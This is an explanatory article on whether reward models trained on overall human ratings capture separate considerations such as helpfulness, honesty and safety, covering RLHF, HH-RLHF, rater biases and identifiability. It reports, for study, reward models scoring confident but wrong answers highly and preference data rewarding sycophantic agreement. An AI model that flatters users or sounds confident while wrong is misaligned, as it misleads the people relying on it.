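# Do reward models separate the considerations behind overall human ratings?

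## What is a reward model, and what would it mean to recover separate considerations?

A reward model is a neural network that gives each reply from an AI system a single number estimating how much people would prefer that reply to the alternatives. Developers of chat assistants train reward models on human judgments, then use the scores to train the assistants. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

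The judgments are mostly overall ratings, in which a person picks the better of two replies without giving reasons. The person may still have had several reasons. One reply may be more useful and the other safer, or one may sound expert but be wrong. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes preference data as a distillation of several objectives, which the reward model reduces to a single number. Whether anyone can recover the separate considerations from such a model matters in practice. For example, a developer whose assistant refuses too many innocent requests would like to reduce the weight on caution without changing the weight on accuracy, which is hard if the model has combined the two.

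### From comparisons to a score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic RLHF procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use the reward model to score the language model's replies and adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Within that process, RLHF is used for style and subtler preferences, which are hard to quantify.

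A reward model usually begins as a copy of a language model. Its builders remove the last layer, the one that predicts the next word, and attach a reward head, a small layer with one output. The network processes the prompt x and the reply y together, and the head turns the result into a score:

r(x, y) = w·h(x, y) + b

Here h(x, y) is the network's internal representation at the last token (a word or piece of a word), a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. The list w holds one learned weight for each number, and w·h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the products. The constant b shifts every score by the same amount.

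The Bradley–Terry model, a rule from statistics, connects scores to choices. It gives each item a hidden strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength is e raised to the power of the score, the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B becomes

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

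The function σ, the logistic function, turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training minimises the average of the following loss over all the comparisons in the dataset:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here y⁺ is the reply the person chose, and y⁻ is the one they rejected. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen reply scores two points higher and 2.13 when the rejected reply does, so training moves the scores of misordered pairs toward the correct order. Training usually adjusts the layers that produce h as well as the head, so the comparisons also shape the representation.

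The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the constant b cancels and comparisons cannot determine it. For the InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI set b afterwards so that replies written by its labellers would average a score of zero. The loss also has no term for helpfulness, honesty or safety, so any combination of h and w that produces the right differences does equally well, however it represents those considerations.

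The last step of RLHF uses the score as a reward. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, trained their assistant to maximise

r_total = r − λ·D

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's distribution of replies has moved from its starting point, and λ sets the penalty for moving. They set λ at 0.001, small enough that the penalty probably had little effect for most of training. They also conceded that they had no good reason to use the raw score as the reward beyond the precedent of earlier work, and suggested that it might be better to punish bad behaviour more heavily. A simpler use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the system generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Either way, the score is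 all that the reward model passes on. A gain from a more useful answer and an equal gain from a safer one have the same effect.

### Two replies with the same score

Suppose that people rate replies for helpfulness and for safety, each from 0 to 5, and that a reward model's score equals the helpfulness rating plus twice the safety rating. Reply A gets 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Reply B gets 1 and 2. The totals are

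A: 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5

B: 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5

The difference is zero, so the model predicts an even split between A and B. It would predict the same split for two identical replies. But A and B differ considerably, since B has two fewer points than A for helpfulness and one more for safety. A third reply with 5 for helpfulness and 0 for safety would also score 5.

The two ratings would show the conflict and let a developer calculate the effect of other priorities, which can't be calculated from the two scores of 5. With equal weights, A scores 4 and B scores 3, and the predicted share for A rises to 73%. With a weight of 3 on safety, A scores 6 and B scores 7, and the predicted share for B is 73%.

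### Helpful, honest and harmless

Researchers most often have in mind three considerations from Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021). *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* defined an AI system as aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for details it lacks. An honest one gives accurate information, with confidence that matches how often it is right, and does not mislead people about its own abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory replies and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts.

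How separate helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are depends partly on how they are defined. Askell and colleagues point out that if failing to act in someone's interest counts as harming them, and harm is never in anyone's interest, then helpfulness and harmlessness are the same criterion. Honesty is also part of that criterion if it matters because people value it. They kept the three headings for practical reasons and considered a fourth, "handleable", for systems that respond to correction. They expected real conflict mainly when different people's interests clash, as when one person wants help building a bomb to use on others. So a reward model that doesn't represent the three separately lacks a division that developers find useful, but that division may not exist in human values.

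The best-known public dataset built around the formula is HH-RLHF, which Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. It has separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, but none for honesty alone. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful reply, so the other reply became the preferred one for training. The researchers told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts.

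Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CLHA*, list the number of comparisons in each part of the public release:

| Part | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, base | 43,835 | 2,354 |
| Helpful, rejection-sampled | 52,421 | 2,749 |
| Helpful, online | 22,007 | 1,137 |
| Harmless, base | 42,537 | 2,312 |
| Total | 160,800 | 8,552 |

The base parts come from conversations with an early assistant. For the rejection-sampled part, the system generated several replies at a time, most often 16, and used an early reward model to select among them. The online part comes from assistants that had already been trained with RLHF. These counts match the rounded ones in Bai and colleagues' paper, except that the paper also includes about 2,000 rejection-sampled red-teaming comparisons, which are not a separate part of the release. Of the training comparisons, 74% are about helpfulness, so a model trained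 on all of them learns from nearly three helpfulness judgments for each harmlessness judgment.

Training on all of the data is common. Anthropic did it for the "HH" models in *Constitutional AI* (2022), and Fang and colleagues merged all four parts. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) includes experiments on a joint set of 70,781 training comparisons, split almost evenly between the two goals. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) counted more than 501 public reward models trained on HH-RLHF as of October 2026.

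Pooling removes the label showing which question the worker was answering, but the prompts give strong hints. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an audit of the dataset, found cooking, history and holidays among the topics of the helpful part, and digital piracy and alcohol among those of the harmless part. The only topic the two parts shared was the generic vocabulary of talking to an assistant. Bai and colleagues suggested that a pooled reward model may in effect classify the prompt first and then score the reply by the standard that fits. Such a model could predict most of the labels without ever making the trade-off between helpfulness and safety within one pair that the weights in the two-reply example describe. Bai and colleagues also dropped every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference, which would tend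 to remove close calls between a useful reply and a safe one, leaving even less evidence of how workers made that trade-off.

The "harmless" label also doesn't mean that a reply is harmless. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the replies that workers had preferred in the harmless part. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the assistant failed to produce a usable answer, and 43.7% were harmful but preferred to something worse. *SEAL* (2024), which tagged the replies in all 160,800 training pairs, reports that 94% of preferred replies were harmless, compared with 90% of rejected ones, and that 78% were helpful, compared with 70%. If 43.7% of the preferred replies in the harmless part are harmful, those alone make up nearly 12% of all preferred replies, twice the share *SEAL*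 reports, so the two studies must use different standards. Under either standard, the label records which of two replies was less bad, so a reward model trained on it learns a relative standard.

### Three meanings of "recover"

Researchers who say a reward model has captured helpfulness or safety may mean any of three things, and it is easy to confuse evidence for one with evidence for another.

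The weakest claim is that a consideration is *readable*, meaning that someone with access to the internal representation h can tell how a reply rates on it. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained on h while the reward model stays fixed. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built such tests for six qualities, including harmlessness, helpfulness and verbosity. Ordinary chat models that had never served as reward models also did fairly well on them, so a successful probe may detect what the network had learned before it saw any comparisons.

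A stronger claim is that a consideration is *separately adjustable*, meaning that changing some part of the network changes that consideration's influence on the score without changing the influence of the others. Testing this requires intervening on the network, such as by switching off units or copying their activity from one model into another. Tanwar and Atanasova did both with reward models trained on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness half, or the two combined, and found many neurons that contribute to both goals.

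The remaining claim is that each consideration is *faithfully weighted*, meaning that the score trades it off against the others at the same rate people do. For example, if raters think a gain of two points in helpfulness exactly offsets a loss of one point in safety, that exchange should leave the score unchanged.

A consideration can be readable without being separately adjustable. For example, a representation could have three entries: the helpfulness rating, the safety rating, and a total, helpfulness plus twice safety, computed by an earlier layer. The head puts a weight of 1 on the total and 0 on the other two. A probe can recover both ratings perfectly, but erasing those two entries leaves every score unchanged, and scaling the total changes the influence of both considerations together. A developer could add a weight on the safety entry, but that would create a route to the score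 that the trained model never had.

Being able to adjust each consideration separately does not guarantee that the weights match the raters' own. Suppose the representation contains only the two ratings, and the head gives them weights of 1 and 2. Each weight can be changed without affecting the other. But if the raters actually give safety a weight of 3, they choose reply B over reply A 73% of the time, while the model predicts 50%. Changing one weight would correct the error, but only if someone noticed it.

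Nor do the three claims form a ladder on which the highest includes the rest. A network whose whole representation is the single total would agree perfectly with raters who weigh safety at 2, and no probe could extract either rating from it, since a total of 5 fits replies A and B equally well. Accuracy on held-out comparisons, the standard measure of a reward model, therefore says little about readability or separate adjustment. (Whether even unlimited comparisons could pin down the separate terms is a mathematical question of its own, and some developers sidestep it with a separate head for each attribute.)

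Faithful weighting is also difficult because people do not always apply the same weights. At the developers' request, OpenAI's labellers put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data for InstructGPT, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A reward model that matched the first set of judgments would have the wrong weights for the second. A reward model's weights may also depend on how the underlying network was trained. Christian and colleagues used ten public reward models to score every token in the models' vocabularies as a one-word answer to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. Two models from the same developer gave very different scores. One put "love" at the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom, while the other favoured "freedom" and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Christian and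 colleagues suspected that harmlessness training had more influence on the first model and helpfulness training on the second. But the two were also built from different language models, and across all ten reward models, the choice of starting model helped explain the differences in scores.

Good average accuracy can also hide a badly weighted consideration. Bai and colleagues tested their largest reward model on comparisons written to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It scored the better reply higher 86% of the time, compared with a reported human average of 75%. Its three most confident mistakes were all failures of honesty, in which it scored a polished but subtly wrong answer far above a better reply that admitted ignorance. Bai and colleagues note that Anthropic researchers had written the misleading answer in the worst case. The reward model had been trained only on text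 from other models, so unfamiliar writing may explain part of that error.

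## What goes into an overall human rating?

How much a reward model could recover depends on what people put into their ratings. Psychologists have long studied the same problem in other settings, where they try to work out how much each feature of something mattered to a person's single verdict on it.

### Working back from verdicts to weights

The standard method is policy capturing. A researcher collects many overall judgments, measures the features, called cues, of each thing judged, and fits a regression that predicts the judgments from the cues. The coefficient on a cue estimates its weight, which is how much the judgment changes when that cue changes and the others stay the same. For example, if a person's overall rating were the helpfulness rating plus twice the safety rating, and the two varied independently, the regression would return weights of 1 for helpfulness and 2 for safety.

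A cue is not quite the same as a consideration. According to the lens model, the theory behind much of this research, a judge cannot observe a quality such as informativeness directly, so they infer it from visible cues such as length.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, applied policy capturing to PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. It contains ratings by 1,396 people of 29,347 replies from 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every reply from 1 to 100. The researchers computed 12 features from the text of each reply and fitted the equation

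rating = c + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + m + p + error

Here c is a baseline for the conversation, the x's are the features, the β's are their weights, m adjusts for which model wrote the reply, and p adjusts for where the reply appeared on the screen. Because each conversation has its own baseline, the weights reflect only differences between replies that the same person saw for the same prompt.

Length had the largest weight. A reply one standard deviation longer than competing replies got 5.56 more points, other things being equal. Relevance to the prompt raised the rating by 3.69 points and lists and headings raised it by 1.93, while refusals and disclaimers lowered it by 2.14. Phrases expressing caution had almost no effect (0.05). The fitted weights have some predictive power, since a similar model ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly.

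But most of the variation remained unexplained. Model identity and screen position accounted for 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all 12 features raised this to only 25.6%. Accuracy may explain some of the rest, since the only proxy for factual content was a count of numbers and capitalised words. The weights also measure associations, not causal effects, so the weight on length may partly reflect the extra information in longer replies.

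### Separate ratings and the halo effect

It seems simpler to ask people to rate each attribute. One difficulty is the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences ratings of separate traits. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this effect in 1920. For example, someone who likes a reply may rate it as more accurate without checking any of its claims.

Two datasets from the chip company Nvidia show how closely such ratings can correlate. For the first, *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 people scored replies from 0 to 4 on five attributes, with one person per reply. For its successor, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) recruited about 1,000 people and had at least three score each reply. The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in both datasets. For the second, it also gives the agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement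 and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Annotator agreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 | 0.548 |

All of these scores come from humans. The scores in UltraFeedback, another well-known preference dataset, come from GPT-4, so correlations among them would describe a model's judgments.

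A correlation of 0.943 means that correctness scores account for 89% of the variation in helpfulness scores. Predictions of helpfulness from correctness alone would typically be off by about 0.4 points on the five-point scale. Verbosity accounts for less than 1% of the variation in helpfulness. If a researcher used both correctness and helpfulness to predict a third, overall rating, the high correlation between them would make their weights hard to estimate. The uncertainty in each weight would be about three times what it would be if the two scores were uncorrelated, so the researcher would need about nine times as many ratings for the same precision.

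The correlation between correctness and helpfulness may come from the replies themselves. A wrong answer to a factual question isn't much help, so the two scores should correlate even if the raters are perfect. The correlation also depends on which replies are in the sample. Coherence correlated less with helpfulness in the second dataset than in the first, which Wang and colleagues attribute to stronger models. Nearly all of the newer replies were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, so coherence could explain less of the variation in helpfulness.

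A rough calculation from the agreement figures suggests that the raters also contribute to the correlation between correctness and helpfulness. Averaging three people's scores would give each attribute a reliability of about 0.92. If a person's errors on correctness were unrelated to their errors on helpfulness, the correlation between the two averages could not exceed about 0.92, even if the two attributes were the same thing. The actual correlation is slightly higher, at 0.943, as we would expect if people who overrate a reply's correctness tend to overrate its helpfulness too. But the margin is small, and the calculation treats the agreement figures as reliabilities, which is only approximately right. Wang and colleagues also discarded about half of all annotations, partly because of disagreement, which makes the figures harder to interpret.

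*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides earlier and more direct evidence. Crowdworkers compared two replies at a time. In some pairs, used as attention checks, both replies came from the same model, but one had been written for a different prompt. The mismatched reply was irrelevant but no more likely to contain false statements, and workers had been told to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt. They still marked the mismatched replies as having more factual errors and self-contradictions, though not as worse on repetition, refusal or formatting. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers formed a quick impression of each reply and let it influence their judgment of specific errors. The effect may be larger where errors are hard to check, since workers agreed least about factual accuracy (0.64) and most about refusal (0.94).

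### Confidence and perceived accuracy

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone makes a reply seem more accurate. They gave models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously, and collected 7,200 annotations of 1,500 replies. One group of workers rated overall quality, a second looked for errors, and a third rated tone. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate how many errors there really were.

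Workers missed factual errors, and they missed more when the reply was assertive. They saw more factual errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own checks found fewer. Cautious replies tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. Ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. The correlation alone doesn't show which causes which, but the error counts show that tone can change how accurate a reply seems. So even a rater who cares only about accuracy may reward confidence, and a reward model that faithfully reproduced that rater's weights would give weight to perceived accuracy.

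In a separate part of the study, Hosking and colleagues regressed the overall scores of 900 replies on ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the prompt counted for much less. This may understate how much raters care about accuracy, because the error labels also came from crowdworkers, and regression tends to give too little weight to factors that are measured noisily.

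### Inferring reasons from comparisons

When a dataset contains only overall ratings, researchers have to add the features afterwards. An influential early example is Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, who studied 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature φ was +1 if reply A had more of it, −1 if reply B did, and 0 for a tie. The researchers then fitted

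P(A over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

This model resembles the Bradley–Terry model in a reward model, but uses named features instead of the network's internal representation. It predicted the human choice in 71.3% of 1,000 held-out comparisons, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

No single feature had a large effect. The strongest changed the chance of winning by about six percentage points, so a reply that led on one such feature and tied on the rest would win 56% of the time. But these effects add up, and a reply that led on four such features would win about 72% of the time. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors, though authoritativeness sometimes ranked first when the researchers left out parts of the data or individual features. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to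 win.

The reliability of these weights depends on GPT-4's labels. The researchers checked labels by hand and got similar results with another model, Claude 2. But both models judged truthfulness by reading the replies, so they could have made some of the same mistakes as people, such as trusting a confident tone.

A weight on agreement also does not show that people reward flattery, because the user may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the question in HH-RLHF and two other datasets, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This suggests that the average weight in Sharma and colleagues' regression reflects both reasonable agreement and sycophancy (telling people what they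 want to hear).

Both studies tested features that the researchers had chosen in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds its own. It has four steps:

1. Convert each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one reply's embedding from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each difference using a dictionary of 32 features, of which about four are active for any given pair.
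3. Have a language model describe each feature in words, and keep only the descriptions that match how the feature behaves on other pairs.
4. Use logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects the human choice, controlling for length.

The first three steps do not use the human choices. They show which preferences a dataset could measure, since a preference can't be measured if the two replies never differ on it. People received the same instruction for PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, which was to start conversations about their values. But PRISM's replies came from 21 models and often differed in whether they engaged with a sensitive question at all. The replies in Community Alignment differed more in content, and came from one model prompted to give four answers with diverse values.

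Across seven datasets, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for reward models trained on the same data. (AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.) Movva and colleagues calculated that the features captured 67% of the reward models' improvement over guessing. The features probably omit accuracy, because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether a reply is correct. The researchers therefore removed questions with objectively correct answers. Sharma and colleagues' features came closer to matching a reward model, perhaps because GPT-4 read the replies and answered a separate question about truthfulness, though the two studies used different data and measures.

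Some of the inferred preferences conflict across datasets. On LMArena, a website where users vote between replies from anonymous models, refusing a request lowered a reply's win rate by 31 percentage points, and many of the refused requests were toxic. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points. A reward model trained on a mixture of the two would be trained on opposite preferences about refusal.

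The refusal feature also affects what reward models learn. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which the feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the relabeled data. It scored 46.2% on a safety test, compared with 8.9% before the labels were reversed. Guessing would score 25%.

A feature that predicts choices can still have a misleading description. In Community Alignment, replies that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. The annotators were mostly centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism seemed unlikely to explain the gap. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. The annotators were probably responding to relevance, but a reward model could learn to penalise the topic itself.

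In Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method by Findeis and colleagues, a language model starts from people's choices in individual comparisons and proposes principles that might explain them. The method then groups similar principles and ranks them by testing them on the data. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from this method and their own on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features from each method, 43 of their own were statistically significant predictors of human choices, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. When they put both sets in the same regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21, which suggests that each method found something the other missed. Movva and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and the counts are weak evidence of how well either method predicts choices overall. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce broad principles,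 such as answering the question directly, and it missed the dislike of refusals on LMArena.

### The wording of the question

The considerations behind a rating also depend on what the rater is asked to judge. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested this in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* by asking 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Some participants ranked them by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated how attractive each face was. To rule out differences in realism, the researchers compared only the two real photographs in each set.

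Participants tended to rank the more attractive face higher whether they were asked about fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006), but the effect was larger for aesthetics (p = 0.028). The sample was small, and participants rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so they may have found some faces more attractive because they had already ranked them highly.

Changing the wording reversed the result. Mannering and colleagues used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard that compared the more attractive real faces with less attractive generated faces. The generated faces won by about 3 points under the fidelity wording, while the real faces won by about 24 under the aesthetic wording.

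Reward models for images show a similar pattern. The researchers edited faces to make them more or less attractive and measured how attractiveness correlated with each model's score. The correlation was 0.30 for ImageReward, whose raters were told to consider fidelity, harmlessness and how well the image matched the text. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.68 for four other models, whose training data emphasized personal taste more. The models also differ in other ways, so the wording of the instructions is only one possible explanation.

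### Are the reasons people give the real ones?

Developers can't rely on people to report their own weights accurately. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have limited access to the causes of their judgments, and often explain them with plausible theories about what should have mattered. Policy-capturing research, as Chen and colleagues summarise it, has found that the weights people report correspond only partly to the weights that researchers recover from their judgments.

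Before rating any replies, PRISM participants stated how important different attributes were to them on a scale from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 90, factual accuracy 89 and safety 81. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who cared more about an attribute also gave it more weight in their ratings. They first measured each attribute with a simple feature of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. With these measures, the average relationship between stated importance and weight was indistinguishable from zero.

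The result changed when they measured the attributes by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the reply. People who said an attribute mattered more to them did give higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it. The average relationship disappeared when they paired each priority with the wrong attribute. So the first result probably reflects the crude text measures more than people's ignorance of their own priorities. The second measure is also limited because it describes a model's reputation across many replies rather than the quality of the reply being rated.

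After each conversation, participants also rated how much each attribute had contributed to their choice. These ratings of contribution closely followed how well participants thought the chosen reply had done on the same attribute, with a standardised association of 0.55, compared with only 0.03 for the matching text feature and 0.045 for length. Yet people perceived longer replies as more factual. Someone who says they chose a reply because it was factual may therefore be describing their impression correctly without knowing that the reply's length contributed to it. Participants also gave both sets of ratings together, after choosing, so they may have adjusted one to fit the other.

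People's comments were more informative when they were about something concrete. People who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less weight to length. This held even when Chen and colleagues counted only earlier conversations.

The reasons people give for their choices also overlap with the inferred ones. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare annotators' explanations for 5,000 Community Alignment choices with the features active in each pair of replies. At least one feature matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. This supports the inferred features, but a match shows only that the annotator mentioned a real difference between the replies, which may not have decided the choice. People may also name too many reasons. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), participants whose choices depended on very few features still reported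 relatively many as relevant.

Any single set of weights also averages over people who differ. Most annotators in Community Alignment preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Some ratings may not reflect a settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often construct an answer on the spot, especially on questions about values. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from the paper's data changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

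## Can overall ratings reveal the separate considerations in principle?

Real ratings are noisy, limited in number and influenced by first impressions. Suppose a developer faced none of these problems and had unlimited comparisons from raters who all followed a known rule. Whether the developer could then work out the separate considerations is a question of identifiability. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call a model identifiable if unlimited data from it would be enough to recover its parameters. If two different sets of parameters produce the same behaviour, the model is not identifiable, and more data cannot show which set is right.

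A developer can learn from comparisons how much weight raters give to considerations that someone has already measured. To identify the considerations themselves, the developer also needs further assumptions about how people choose or information from elsewhere.

### When someone has already measured the considerations

Suppose every reply comes with a helpfulness rating and a safety rating, and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with a score of w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × safety. Each win rate P then gives an equation for the weights:

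log(P / (1 − P)) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences between the two replies in helpfulness and safety. In the earlier example, reply A was two points more helpful than reply B and one point less safe. If A wins half the time, then 2w₁ − w₂ = 0, so safety counts twice as much as helpfulness. If, in a second pair, the replies differ only by one point of helpfulness and the more helpful one wins 73% of the time, then w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. With d considerations, the developer needs d pairs whose differences are linearly independent.

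With limited data, stronger correlation between the considerations makes their weights less certain. Correctness and helpfulness, for example, are correlated in *HelpSteer2*. Suppose most comparisons are close, the difference between the two responses on each consideration has a standard deviation of 1, and the differences on the two considerations have correlation ρ. With N comparisons, the typical error in each weight is about 2 / √(N(1 − ρ²)). The table shows this error for 10,000 comparisons.

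| Correlation | Error in each weight | Error in w₁ + w₂ | Error in w₁ − w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.040 |
| 0.9 | 0.046 | 0.021 | 0.089 |
| 0.99 | 0.142 | 0.020 | 0.283 |

At a correlation of 0.99, the estimate of a weight whose true value is 0.2 would be negative about 8% of the time, and the developer would need 50 times as many comparisons to get the same precision as without correlation. But the sum of the weights would still be easy to estimate. If the correlation reached 1, the developer could learn only the sum from the comparisons, because weights of 1 and 2 would lead to the same choices as weights of 3 and 0.

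### When the considerations must be discovered

A reward model trained on overall ratings has only the choices, which determine the differences between total scores and nothing more, even with unlimited data. (They determine that much only if a chain of comparisons links every reply to every other, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains.)

Many sets of considerations can produce the same totals. In the example, helpfulness and safety contribute 3 and 2 to reply A, and 1 and 4 to reply B, so each reply totals 5. Two other considerations could contribute 5 and 0 to A, and 0 and 5 to B, without changing the totals or any choice. In general, adding any function of the reply to one part of the score and subtracting it from another leaves the total unchanged.

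Requiring each consideration to be a linear function of the network's internal representation h helps only a little. The score w·h stays the same if we replace h with Ah, for any invertible matrix A, and adjust the weights w to compensate. Each entry of Ah may mix all the entries of h.

A version of this problem arises in factor analysis, which explains many observed variables, such as test scores, by a few hidden ones. Rotating the axes of the hidden variables leaves the fit unchanged, so researchers have to choose a rotation by convention. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) notes that they can use a method such as varimax, which looks for a simple pattern.

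*DSReg* (2026), a paper on learning representations of physical scenes, illustrates why this matters. A representation that mixes an object's position with the lighting predicts the scene as well as one that separates them. But a controller that can change only one entry of the mixed representation cannot move the object without also changing the light. To separate position from lighting, the learner needs a signal that changes when the representation is rotated.

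### If raters can decline to choose

Raters might give such a signal by declining to choose. In experiments that Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir published in 1992, people put off decisions more often when the options involved more conflict. So if a rater can't choose between two replies, it may be because one is better in some ways and worse in others.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, worked out how much this could reveal. They studied sequences of actions, but the argument also applies to replies. Their raters have four possible answers: the first is better, the second is better, the two are equal, or the two are incomparable. Let δ be the list of differences between the replies on d considerations, with each consideration scaled so that the total score is a plain sum. Let S be the sum of the differences,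 and let D be their spread, the square root of the sum of squared deviations from their average. Each answer gets a score:

first better: S/2

second better: −S/2

equal: α

incomparable: γD + β

The probability of an answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of these exponentials for all four answers. The constants α and β describe how readily the rater gives the last two answers, and γ describes the rater's sensitivity to conflict. Without the last two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

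The theorem has generous assumptions. Raters follow the model exactly, and the developer has unlimited data and knows how many considerations there are. Each consideration is a linear function of features the developer already has, though the developer does not know which function. The comparisons are also varied enough to reveal these functions. With k features, this takes at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct feature differences, or about 8.4 million for a representation with 4,096 entries, and at least one of the differences must appear at two different sizes.

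Under these assumptions, the developer can recover S from how often raters prefer the first reply to the second. The developer can also recover γD + β from how often raters answer "incomparable", and can separate γD from β using the pairs that differ in the same way by different amounts. But the answers depend on the considerations only through S and γD, so any other set of considerations that gives the same S and γD for every pair would produce the same data.

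Drago and colleagues' Theorem 3.5 shows that, with two considerations, the developer still can't tell two things: which consideration is which, and how strongly they conflict. The strength of the conflict is unknown because only the product of γ and D is identifiable. Suppose the first reply is better by 3 points on one consideration and 1 on the other. Tripling the gap between these numbers while keeping their sum the same gives 5 and −1. A rater with a third of the sensitivity to conflict would then give the same answers, so the data can't even show whether the first reply is better on both considerations or worse on one.

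With three or more considerations, there are infinitely many other solutions. One comes from the matrix

U = (2/d)·11ᵀ − I

where 1 is a column of ones and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying δ by U replaces each difference with twice the average difference minus the original. For two considerations, this turns (a, b) into (b, a), which only swaps them. For three, it turns (3, 0, 0) into (−1, 2, 2). In the first case, the reply is three points more helpful and equally honest and harmless. In the second, it is one point less helpful and two points better on each of the others. The sum is 3 and the spread is √6 in both cases. With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, for example, raters in both cases would prefer the first reply 46% of the time and the second 2%, and would call the two equal 17% of the time and incomparable 35%.

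The matrix U preserves the sum and spread of every possible set of differences, so applying it to all the replies leaves the whole dataset unchanged. Geometrically, with three considerations it is a half-turn around the line on which all three are equal. Any other angle works too:

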